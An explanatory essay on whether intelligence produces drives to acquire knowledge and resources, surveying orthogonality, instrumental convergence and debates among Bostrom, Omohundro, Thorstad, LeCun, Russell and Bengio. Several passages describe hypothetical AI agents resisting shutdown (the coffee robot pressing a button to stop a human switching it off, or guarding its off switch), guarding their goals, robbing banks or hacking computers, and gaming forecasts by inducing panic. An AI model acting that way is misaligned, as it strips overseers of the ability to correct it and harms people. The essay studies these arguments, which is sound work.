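# Does intelligence bring a drive to acquire knowledge and resources?

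## The question and the terms it needs

Whether intelligence brings a drive to acquire knowledge and resources is disputed in the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI). The question concerns animals and people as well as machines. Some thinkers hold that any system able to model the world will come to want more knowledge, more resources and more control over its surroundings. Others regard intelligence as a capacity that does not itself produce wants, and trace such drives to goals, evolution, feeling or training.

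Mathematics offers a clear example, because a system trying to prove a theorem can use more computing time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an unreleased AI system's proof that the equations for the motion of fluids can break down in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 AI agents in the work. The agents took about 88 hours, sent 2.7 million messages and produced some 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to company figures that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes in a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's. Willison estimated that the output for all the problems OpenAI tried in that effort, about 300 billion tokens, would cost $15 million at the public prices of the company's GPT-6 Astra model.

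Such a system can also use other people's theorems. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Rethlas, a proving agent that relies heavily on a search engine for known results. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The working guide to that proof in Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, includes a census of the published results that the computer-checked version uses.

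These cases leave open whether being intelligent makes such a system want computing time and theorems, because people gave the systems access to both. OpenAI's staff chose to launch the agents, and Rethlas's designers equipped it to search the literature. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a program that would acquire resources itself. Its makers set it to solve the Riemann hypothesis, and it takes over the resources of the Earth to build more powerful computers. Several separate steps lie between a system that uses what its makers give it and Minsky's program, and much of the disagreement comes from people treating those steps as one.

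### Intelligence, world models and agents

The word "intelligence" covers at least two abilities. Some people mean skill at prediction, such as predicting the next word in a text or tomorrow's weather. Others mean skill at reaching goals. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro, whose work started much of the debate about AI drives, uses the second meaning. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. Under that definition, every intelligent system has a goal, so we can conclude that intelligence brings goals without examining any systems. If intelligence means skill at prediction, whether it brings goals remains an open question.

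Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. This definition includes the ability to serve a goal, but no particular goal. Stuart Armstrong, in *Arguing Orthogonality, Published Form*, finds that the word carries too many connotations and would prefer "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality". Those terms may be better, but writers still use "intelligence", so it helps to check which ability they mean before agreeing or disagreeing.

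A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict what will happen, including the results of possible actions. A theorem prover's world model might include an estimate of how likely a proof attempt is to succeed with another day of computing. A weather program has a limited world model and uses it only to issue forecasts.

An agent is a system that chooses actions based on its beliefs in order to bring about outcomes it prefers. The weather program is not an agent because it has no preferences, such as for sunshine over rain. Nor is a thermostat, which controls the heating without having beliefs. Some textbooks do call a thermostat an agent, which is harmless in engineering but unhelpful when asking where wants come from.

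### Goals, utility and drives

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. For a prover whose final goal is a proof, finding a useful lemma and getting more computing time are both instrumental goals. The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. One mathematician reads a paper because it may contain a lemma she needs, while her colleague reads it because he likes to know. An onlooker could not tell them apart until they found the lemma, when she would stop reading and he would continue.

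Economists and AI researchers have a standard measure for comparing such choices, expected utility, which is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the prover values a proof at 100 and a failure at 0. With the computing time it already has, its chance of success is 40%, so the expected utility of carrying on is 0.4 × 100 = 40. Extra computing time would raise the chance to 60%, but the electricity would cost 5 on the same scale. Asking for the extra time then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 100 − 5 = 55, so an agent that maximises expected utility will ask. If the electricity cost 25, asking would have an expected utility of 35, and the same agent would carry on with the time it had.

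The 40% and the 60% in that sum come from the prover's world model, so a better model would make them more accurate. The 100 doesn't come from the model, because a forecast of what will happen doesn't rank outcomes as better or worse. If the value of a proof were 0 and the electricity were ignored, both options would score 0 however accurate the forecasts were. This separation is a feature of the formalism, and people disagree about whether a real system could model the world in depth and still rank nothing.

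"Drive" is the term most likely to mislead. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, applies it to "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In ordinary psychology, a drive is a felt urge, like hunger. Bostrom points out that the word invites confusion between the two senses, and gives the example of filing a tax return. Most people in modern societies have good reason to file one, because it avoids trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want. Filing is a drive in Omohundro's sense, but nobody would call it an urge. A claim that AI systems will have a drive to acquire resources therefore need not imply that they crave anything. It also doesn't imply that the tendency is unstoppable, since the definition allows for designers to counteract it.

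### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. He pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point. For example, a superintelligent system's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay or to calculate the digits of pi.

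He thinks people resist this because the only clever minds they have met are human ones, which are very similar to each other compared with the range of possible minds. Even an alien would presumably have evolved, so it would not be surprising if it cared about food, injury and offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of those for their own sake.

Bostrom qualifies the thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and could alter itself would not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only what is logically possible, not how easy a given combination of intelligence and goals would be to build or which goals a given training method will tend to produce.

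David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without some desire. This would answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is truly worth wanting and then want it. Bostrom finds support in Hume but does not depend on him. He argues that even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way except for any that fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on whether it is, but argues that the man could still be a superb planner.

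The reply works partly because Bostrom limits "intelligence" to prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Someone who thinks that full understanding includes caring about the right things can accept all of this and still say that the Tuesday man lacks understanding. Whoever is right, a system with very odd aims could still have great influence on the world, and that is the possibility that matters in practice.

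The thesis is also narrower than people often assume. It concerns only final goals, so agents with completely different final goals could still share instrumental ones. It doesn't settle whether an intelligent system must have a final goal at all.

### Four claims that people run together

With these terms in hand, the statement that intelligence leads to acquisition breaks up into four:

- Intelligence by itself creates wants. A prover to which nobody had given a task would start to collect theorems and computing time anyway.
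- Goals and intelligence together create reasons to acquire. Once the prover has a theorem to prove, more computing time would improve its chances, and it is able to work this out.
- Agents act on those reasons. The prover asks for the computing time, or takes it.
- They do so without limit. The prover keeps adding computers long after another one has stopped making much difference.

A person can reject the claim that intelligence by itself brings a drive to acquire knowledge and resources and still accept everything else on the list. Bostrom comes close to this position. He thinks an agent seeks knowledge and resources because they serve its goals, and that a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would serve those goals.

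The remaining claims are easy to confuse because the best-known statement of instrumental convergence joins two of them in one sentence. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals share some instrumental goals, such as gaining resources and knowledge. Bostrom states that several things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and many different situations, "implying" that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the word "implying", and his paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) splits the sentence into parts and names each one.

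Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would increase the chances of success for a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. The first claim can be true without the second, because an agent may not pursue everything that would help it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Like the price of electricity in the prover's calculation, these concerns can outweigh the usefulness of extra resources by the agent's own standards. Thorstad mentions but sets aside a further difficulty, which is that many arguments from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit treat artificial agents as maximisers of something like expected utility, and real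 systems may not fit that description.

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the stronger claim that many agents would pursue such things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad pursues money in the sense that he is happy to draw a monthly salary. Far fewer people would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks total control over mankind, in part because most people find the prospect unappealing. Evidence that agents like to have resources therefore falls far short of showing that they would take everything.

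Defenders of the stronger claims reply that scruples keep Thorstad from robbing a bank, and an artificial agent may have none. If an agent cared about only one thing, the gap between what would help it and what it would do would be much smaller. Thorstad accepts that AI systems may well have goals their makers did not intend, but he asks how far those goals would be from the intended ones. A system that valued humans drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, the usual term for having undesirable goals, but it would endanger no one. Indifference to the fate of humanity is a much larger fault, and the claim that AI systems would have it needs a separate argument. The two sides disagree less about whether resources are useful than about how much weight an artificial agent would give to reasons against acquiring them.

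Limitless acquisition also differs from catastrophic acquisition. An agent could collect published theorems forever without harming anyone, and an agent that eventually stops could still cause a disaster first. Even an agent with a modest goal may keep acquiring resources. *The Superintelligent Will* describes, in a footnote, an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, with each check adding less certainty than the last. It would continue as long as no alternative had a higher expected utility. The example depends on checking using up nothing, or almost nothing, that the agent values. If the agent has any reason to save electricity, it will eventually stop checking.

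### Where a drive could come from

A prover might take over a neighbouring computer because it has worked out that the machine would speed up the proof, or simply because it has learned a habit of taking computers. In the first case it should stop seeking computers once it has the proof, while in the second it may take them even when they are of no use to it. Predicting or preventing such behaviour therefore requires knowing its source, and the literature proposes five main candidates.

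A drive to acquire knowledge and resources could come from reasoning about goals. Omohundro and Bostrom describe how an agent with almost any aim would work out that both would help. Designers can also build the drive in by rewarding discovery, or influence over the surroundings, for its own sake. Evolution may have given animals and people a similar drive, if ancestors who sought out food, territory and information left more descendants. Feeling is a more contentious possible source. A being that can suffer or enjoy has a stake in what happens to it, and might therefore want the means to change it. Training could leave a language model, a program that learns to predict and produce text, with acquisitive habits that nobody intended, either because it learned from the writings of acquisitive people or because its trainers rewarded it for finishing tasks by whatever means worked.

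## Whether a system that only models the world wants anything

The strongest claim about intelligence and acquisition is that even a theorem prover with no task would start collecting theorems and computing time. If David Hume was right about motivation, it would not. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he wrote that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", arguing that reasoning can only show how ideas relate, as arithmetic does, or trace causes and effects. A merchant adds up a customer's account because he wants to know what the customer owes him, and the sum would not move him to act if he cared nothing about the money. Likewise, knowing what an action would cause gives people a reason to act only if they care about one of the effects.

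Learning can still change what a person wants. A reader commenting on Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* (2015), an essay about Hume and Kant, gives the example of someone who wants to drink from a glass they think contains gin, then learns that it contains petrol. They no longer want to drink it, but they still like gin. Hume's claim is about desires like the taste for gin, which do not rest on a belief about how to get something else.

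Hume gave the last section of the second book of the *Treatise* to curiosity, or the love of truth. He classed it as a passion and compared it to hunting, where much of the pleasure lies in the chase. On his account, a mind that reasoned perfectly but had no passions would not even want to know things.

The best-known modern version of the argument is Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article by the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. A system therefore needs a goal before it can use its intelligence, and natural selection gave animals theirs. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal fight without making it want to. Because AI systems did not evolve, Zador and LeCun see no reason for them to have a survival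 instinct. In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, the psychologist Steven Pinker similarly blames the fear of AI takeover on a muddled idea of intelligence that owes too much to Nietzsche's will to power.

Zador and LeCun draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Zador and LeCun conclude that the urge to dominate correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence. This is reasonable evidence about domination but weak evidence about acquisition, because an orangutan that dominates nobody still has to find fruit and remember where it grows.

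### The coffee robot

The article started an argument on Facebook, and somebody later posted the transcript as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, replied to LeCun and Zador with a small example. It was a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent acts step by step and each action changes the situation with certain probabilities. In the example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

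Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of the human interfering is 2%. Leaving the human alone has an expected utility of 0.98. Pressing the button has an expected utility of 1, so the best plan includes pressing it, however small the chance of interference is. Russell stressed that the robot has no hatred, no built-in survival instinct and no desire for power. It has a reason to stay switched on because it cannot fetch the coffee when switched off.

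LeCun replied that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world, where people clever enough to build such a machine were foolish enough to give it a bad objective with no safeguards. He pointed out that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once the coffee arrives, and that designers could add safeguards to the objective and correct it when something went wrong. He added that the machine would still be vulnerable to physical attack, and that a second machine built only to stop it would win, since he thinks specialised machines always beat general ones.

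A safeguard that penalized pressing the button by 0.05 would lower the expected utility of pressing it to 0.95, and the robot would leave the human alone. But the robot has other options. Zador thought killing the human was an unnatural solution that would invite retaliation, and suggested that an all-powerful robot could instead put a force field around its off switch. A penalty for harming people would not prevent that, and Russell replied that designers also want to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. He saw no hope of working out the right objective in advance and then installing it.

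LeCun and Russell also drew opposite lessons from Facebook. LeCun said that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and he took this as proof that people fix objectives when bad effects appear. Russell took the same case as proof that competent people had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and acted as a kind of moderator, thought the dispute came down to whether people could handle the gap between what they want and what they tell machines to do. He suspected that a 99.9% chance of success would satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell.

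The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests about whether intelligence brings wants. Russell gave his robot a desire for coffee at the start, and he did not claim that a robot with no task would mind being switched off. His example supports the claim that goals and intelligence together create reasons to acquire things or stay in operation, but it does not show how common such reasons are. The AI researcher Alex Turner, who reviewed the debate on his site turntrout, complains that nobody in it realised they should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan, given the environment and the objectives an agent might have.

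### LeCun's position in 2026

In February 2026 Bengio told a summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without any goal, because goals would give them drives and desires. The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces LeCun's reply that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He thinks language models are unsafe because they have no objective and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. He would build systems that can only fulfil the goals people give them, within guardrails, and his confidence in this design assumes that people will choose those goals well.

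Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reported that by October 2026 LeCun had "zero concerns" about a recent run of incidents with rogue AI agents, because he thinks the agents did what people had asked of them. In Seoul that month he called AI takeover science fiction. One reason he gave, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, was that present AI is not clever enough to control humanity. That reason fits badly with the comparison to horns, because if a lack of intelligence prevents a takeover, more intelligence would remove the obstacle. He also expects AI to improve gradually across many fields, so he thinks no all-powerful system could suddenly appear.

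He also argues from human behavior that the smartest people often have no wish to rule. In November 2026 the Chinese account Web3天空之城 (2026), in *杨立昆：超级AI会夺权统治世界吗？*, headlined a video of him with this remark, and the point also appears in the 2019 article. It's probably fair as a casual observation, and one clever person without ambition is enough to show that intelligence doesn't always produce it. But clever people have other things they want to do, and most of them would lose a lot by trying to seize power, so their lack of interest is weak evidence about a system with one goal and nothing to lose.

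### Philosophers who give reason its own ends

Aristotle opens the *Metaphysics* by stating that all human beings by nature desire to know. As evidence, he cites the pleasure people take in their senses, especially sight, even when they have no use for what they see. He made this claim about humans and did not extend it to all reasoning beings. In *On the Soul*, he wrote that thought does not appear to move an animal unless desire is also present, so his view is closer to Hume's than the opening of the *Metaphysics* suggests.

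Kant held that reason can judge which ends deserve pursuit, as well as find the means to them, and that the ability to set ends distinguishes humanity from animals. The *Critique of Pure Reason* begins with the remark that human reason faces questions it can neither dismiss nor answer, which comes close to a built-in drive for knowledge. But Kant was describing human reason, and a machine can answer questions without posing any of its own.

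In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant argues that a rational being necessarily wills the development of all its abilities, because they are useful for all sorts of possible purposes. This closely resembles the modern argument for instrumental convergence and has the same limit, since abilities are useful only to a being that has some purpose.

The philosopher Sasha Mudd applied the dispute between Hume and Kant to AI in an October 2026 essay in *Aeon*. Neely (2026), in *Boards ask how a model performs*, explains that Mudd traces much of the field back to Hume. Designers judge an AI system by how well it optimises goals that come from outside it. Whoever controls the objective then decides whether those goals are worth pursuing, often without any debate. Mudd writes that "what cannot be justified openly is smuggled in as architecture". She worries that people will get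 used to machines predicting and nudging them, and lose the habit of asking which ends deserve their allegiance. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *Why real intelligence is something more than optimisation*, praises her account of both philosophers but disagrees with her, and says she should have discussed Hume's moral sense, which Downes counts among the passions.

If Kant and Mudd are right, a system that only optimises lacks an important part of reason. It won't necessarily acquire that part as it gets better at optimising. A future system that did judge its own ends might decide to seek knowledge, but it might equally decide that it knew enough.

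The essay from Oxford University Press describes one way the goals of intelligent beings could converge. Even followers of Hume agree that every rational agent wants knowledge, because understanding the world helps with any goal. Superintelligent beings might therefore study the universe until they discovered some cosmic purpose, and the discovery might change what all of them wanted. Their initial desire for knowledge is instrumental, so it depends on their already having goals. The later change also requires that a discovery can replace a desire without relying on another desire, which Hume denied.

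In blog posts from the 2010s, including *Against Orthogonality* and *Will-to-Think*, the British philosopher Nick Land argues that intelligence has a value of its own, which is more intelligence. He reasons that a superior mind would answer any problem better, so he puts making such minds ahead of every other aim. He adds that an intelligence that worked to improve itself would outcompete one that aimed at anything else.

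Becoming cleverer takes time and resources, which weakens the argument about problems. A prover with a day left and a nearly complete proof does better to finish the proof than to improve itself, even if a cleverer prover would have written it faster. Better thinking is useful for most aims, but that doesn't make it more important than those aims. The argument about competition is better, and it may well describe which minds would spread in a ruthless contest. Even there, an agent that wanted paperclips could improve itself to help it make them, then go back to making them when it was safe. Land would need to show that wanting paperclips slows such an agent down enough to make it lose.

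Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes a middle position in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024). She rejects both Land's view that goals converge as intelligence grows and the strong form of orthogonality, in which intelligence and goals vary independently. She argues that an agent's goals depend on the concepts it uses to describe the world, and that learning changes those concepts. Suppose people tell a theorem prover to prove every truth of arithmetic. It then learns from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no consistent system of axioms it could write down will prove them all. It now has to decide what would count as success, which its original goal doesn't specify.

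Taylor also notes that real agents have limited computing power, and that their traits do not all divide neatly into beliefs and values. A habit of focusing on some things and ignoring others, for example, affects both what an agent learns and what it does. Such traits make a system's goals harder to predict.

Her argument gives no reason to expect the changes to favour knowledge or resources, and it starts from an agent that already has goals.

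### How a predictor works and where choice can enter

A weather program can be built as a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable settings. During training, software compares each forecast with the weather that followed, calculates an error score and adjusts the settings in the direction that would have lowered that score. After many repetitions, the forecasts become good. The finished program takes today's readings and outputs a probability of rain.

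Training a forecasting program favours settings that give a low error, but that doesn't mean the finished program values a low error. It performs the same calculation whether or not anyone checks the forecast. If a sensor breaks, the forecast gets worse and the program does nothing about it, because requesting a repair isn't part of its calculation.

This changes if designers let the program choose its own data. Suppose it can send a weather balloon to one of ten sites, and picks the site where it expects the readings to improve its forecasts most. It is now a small agent whose goal is better forecasts, because it ranks its options by their expected results. Some theories of the brain go further and treat all action as a way of reducing prediction error. But the weather program can choose a site only because its designers added a set of actions and a rule for ranking them, neither of which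 would have come from more accurate modelling.

Choice can also enter less visibly, when a forecast affects the event it predicts. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this effect in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Suppose a program publishes the probability of a run on a bank. If it announces 10%, customers stay calm and the true chance is 10%. If it announces 95%, they panic and the true chance is 95%. Either forecast is correct once published. A common error score is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. The average error is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the calm forecast and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the alarming one. The program scores better by causing the panic, because the outcome is then closer to certain and easier to predict.

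Whether a real program would learn to do this depends on its training. If it learns only from old records, which its forecasts could not have influenced, training cannot favour the alarming forecast for its effects. If it keeps learning by trial and error from the results of its published forecasts, training could push it towards making the world more predictable, even though nobody gave it that aim. This is the best argument that prediction can turn into something like a desire for control, but it applies only when the program has a feedback loop as well as a good model.

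The most direct way to get an agent from a predictor is to build one around it. LeCun's slides *A Path to AI* (2017) show prediction and the objective as separate parts of an agent, with the objective measuring the agent's "happiness". He has kept to that plan. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a talk in Paris in which he called for systems that learn world models from their senses and plan actions to fulfil an objective. In such a system, the predictor still only predicts the result of each possible action. The objective scores those results, and the system carries out the action with the best score.

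### Scientist AI and the pressure to build agents

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Michael Cohen, Damiano Fornasiere and others propose building very capable AI that remains a predictor. Their system, Scientist AI, is meant to explain the world rather than act in it to please or imitate people.

A Scientist AI has two main parts. A world model produces theories that might explain the available observations, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If several theories fit the evidence, the answer should reflect all of them, so that the system doesn't become confident in one just because it is convenient. The system should also try to explain why a person wrote a sentence in its training data, rather than assume the sentence is true or copy it. A language model that copies ambitious writers may produce ambitious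 plans, whereas a Scientist AI should work out why somebody would write them.

Bengio and his colleagues see agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the ability to affect the world, and they try to keep the intelligence while limiting the other two. They would have their proposed system, the Scientist AI, answer as if its answers had no effect on the world, to avoid self-fulfilling forecasts. One use they propose is as a guardrail for other AI. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and a simple rule would block the action if that probability was too high.

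The paper describes a very capable system without goals, and does so without obvious contradiction, but it is a research plan and doesn't yet show that such a system can stay free of goals. A weakness of the design is that a person could ask the Scientist AI which action would be most likely to make them rich, carry out the answer, and ask again. The Scientist AI would still want nothing, but together with the person it would form an effective agent.

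Holden Karnofsky suggested building AI as a tool like Google Maps, which displays a route and leaves the driving to the user. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen replies that an AI that acts for itself will beat one that waits for a human to approve each step, especially where speed matters, as in trading shares, so Gwern expects companies to remove the human.

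In 2016 DeepMind described an AI system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in the data centres of its parent company, Google. Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, and by 2018 DeepMind had given a new version direct control, with safety limits and a way for operators to take over.

Gwern also argues that a system will learn better if it can choose which data to study, which calculations to run and when to stop. He therefore expects agents to become more intelligent than tools. If he is right, anyone who wants the best predictor has a reason to give it some choice over its own learning. But the "want" in his title is a figure of speech, and the pressure he describes is on the people who build AI. He gives no reason to think that a system that never sought knowledge would begin to seek it.

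### Why good agents have world models

Jonathan Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its surroundings. The theorem does not show that a system with such a model must have goals. The proof assumes that the agent can observe its surroundings completely, that their rules are fixed, and that the agent can get from any situation to any other.

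The proof works by recovering the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a lever works 70% of the time, and an experimenter wants to find this out by watching an agent. The experimenter gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can bet that the lever will work at most six times in ten pulls, or that it will work more than six times. The agent's first move shows which bet it has chosen. A good agent bets on "more than six", which succeeds about 65% of the time. When the experimenter moves the dividing line to seven, the agent bets on "at most seven", which succeeds about 62% of the time. This switch shows that the agent treats the lever as working about seven times in ten.

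Longer goals allow a more accurate estimate. The theorem's maximum error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so goals four times as long cut it by about half. The agent doesn't have to be perfect, although a higher failure rate makes the estimate worse. Richens and his colleagues also show that the result fails for agents that only look one step ahead, because such an agent can always pick the best next move without its choices revealing how likely each outcome is.

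The theorem does not show that a system with a world model must have goals, because it starts with an agent that already pursues whatever goals the experimenter sets. The experimenter could write the recovered probabilities in a table, which would be a world model that does nothing. An agent set to pull the lever and an agent set to stop anyone pulling it could both use the same table.

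## How having a goal gives reasons to gather resources

The best-known arguments for instrumental convergence are about what would help an agent achieve a goal it already has. Omohundro published his version in 2008, and Bostrom published a more cautious one in 2012.

### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro illustrates his argument with a robot that wants only to win games of chess. The argument runs roughly as follows:

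1. The robot has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it.
2. It can predict the effects of changing its own software and hardware. A better search algorithm would help in every later game, so the robot has a strong reason to improve itself.
3. A careless change could damage its goal, and every later game would suffer. The robot therefore studies how it works and writes its goal down as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number according to how desirable it is.
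4. It removes inconsistencies from its preferences, because they waste resources.
5. It protects its utility function and itself. A robot that also wanted to play draughts would play less chess, and one that somebody had unplugged would play none.
6. Almost every goal takes space, time, matter and energy, so the robot acquires more of them. Nothing in its goal makes it care who gets hurt.

Omohundro's example of an inconsistency is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller could drive in circles forever, using up time and petrol without ending up better off by their own standards. Evolution and markets remove only the weaknesses that competitors already exploit, but Omohundro expects a machine that can inspect its own design to look for all its weaknesses, and to fix them if that doesn't take too many resources.

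The robot also has to protect the way it keeps score. If it stored a count of the games it had won, and its goal were to make that count as high as possible, it could change the number and never play again. Omohundro thinks designers can avoid this by defining the goal as winning actual games.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes what acquiring resources might involve for a chess-playing robot. The robot would want money for chess books and tutors, and more computing power, so it has a reason to rob banks and break into computers. It also has a reason to explore, because finding resources early lets it use them for longer and keeps them from others, and a reason to waste less of what it already has. Omohundro compares the result to a paranoid sociopath fixated on chess, and recommends giving such systems cooperative goals and making laws to restrain them.

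Ordinary chess programs don't try to gather resources. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University website, objects that an algorithm's goal has no meaning outside the search space its designers gave it. This is right about a program that can only make legal chess moves, because none of those moves can acquire resources outside the game. But Omohundro's robot can predict how events outside the game would affect its results, and it can act on those predictions. His argument therefore applies only to systems that have a broad world model and a broad range of actions as well as a goal.

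### Bostrom's list and its exceptions

Bostrom leaves out the steps about self-modification and consistent preferences. He argues directly from usefulness: intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things because getting them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized". His list of instrumental goals overlaps heavily with the earlier one:

| The 2008 list | The 2012 list |
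|---|---|
| Improving oneself and becoming more rational | Cognitive enhancement |
| Protecting the utility function from change | Goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals) |
| Protecting the measurement of utility from corruption | No separate entry |
| Protecting oneself | Self-preservation |
| Acquiring resources | Resource acquisition |
| Using resources efficiently | Technological perfection |

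Neither list has a separate entry for knowledge. Bostrom discusses it under cognitive enhancement, because better information leads to better decisions. In his 2013 version, Omohundro groups knowledge with resources and expects systems to get information by trading, spying, breaking in or building better sensors.

Bostrom thinks more knowledge isn't always worth having. An agent with reliable expert advisers may need little knowledge of its own, and learning takes time, effort and storage. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. Information that will never affect a decision is worthless to an agent that doesn't value knowledge for its own sake. Some agents may even want to stay ignorant of certain facts.

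Bostrom is also less worried than Omohundro about incoherent beliefs. A bookmaker can exploit them by offering a set of bets that each look good yet together guarantee a loss. But an agent that never expects to meet such a bookmaker, or that refuses all bets, loses little by keeping its incoherent beliefs, and it saves the effort of fixing them.

Better technology has drawbacks too, and an agent may have no use for it or may fear that rebels would use it. An agent that can't easily gather resources and turn them into something useful may do better to use what it has than to invest it in getting more. Competitors may already have taken everything within reach. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds stranger exceptions, such as an agent whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. It also describes two AI systems with the same goal, where the weaker one might destroy itself so that the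 stronger one can pursue the goal alone.

Bostrom is most concerned about an agent with open-ended goals that is in a position to become the first superintelligence. Being first could let it shape the whole future, so it would place a very high value on becoming more intelligent.

### Acquiring without an urge to acquire

An agent can have reason to acquire things without enjoying it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates this with a story in Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*. Plane passengers buy tickets because they want to go somewhere, but someone who notices that nobody can board without a ticket concludes that they must all love buying tickets and would probably buy another if he offered them one.

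An agent that wanted only paperclips would treat resources like those tickets. It would not dismantle a working paperclip factory for the metal, at least until the factory had made all the paperclips it was going to make. If the agent also valued resources for their own sake, it might hoard steel that it could have turned into paperclips. People do have separate urges of this kind, such as curiosity, which Yudkowsky attributes to natural selection.

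Yudkowsky also warns that a useful strategy isn't always the best one available. A $20,000 ticket to San Francisco would get a traveller there, but a sensible traveller would buy the $400 one. To show that agents will choose a strategy, we have to show that it beats the alternatives, not just that it beats doing nothing. He thinks "acquire resources" is broad enough to pass this test for most goals, while something as specific as mining with pickaxes probably isn't.

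### A model with regions and resources

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modeled the argument mathematically to find out when an agent would leave alone a part of the world it didn't care about.

The model divides the world into regions, such as a workshop and a forest. Each region has a state, which can change at every step depending on what the agent does there. The agent divides a pool of resources among the regions. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there, and those actions may use up resources or produce new ones. One action, halting, is always available and needs no resources.

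The agent stops acting in every region after a finite number of steps. It scores each region's final state, adds up the scores, and chooses a plan with the highest total from those it could carry out. An agent is indifferent to the forest if it gives the forest the same score whatever happens there.

In the model, Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a series of actions in one region a "cheap lunch" if it replaces the resources it uses and also produces something new. Their example is building solar panels, because the panels eventually replace the energy used to make them. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start.

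The first theorem concerns an agent that doesn't care what happens to the forest and could take resources from it without a net loss and without disrupting its best plan. At least one of the agent's best plans then includes taking resources from the forest. The result is weak because leaving the forest alone might be equally good.

The second theorem removes the tie. Suppose the workshop can reach a score of 10 without timber and 12 with it. The agent is indifferent to the trees themselves, so the forest scores 3 with or without them. Any plan that leaves the forest alone scores at most 13, while cutting timber can score 15. Every best plan therefore takes something from the forest.

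By the third theorem, the agent would still damage the forest if it cared about it only a little. If it valued the forest's best state 1 point more than its worst, the 2 points gained in the workshop would outweigh any damage. If the difference were 5 points, the theorem would no longer apply, and the agent might leave the forest alone.

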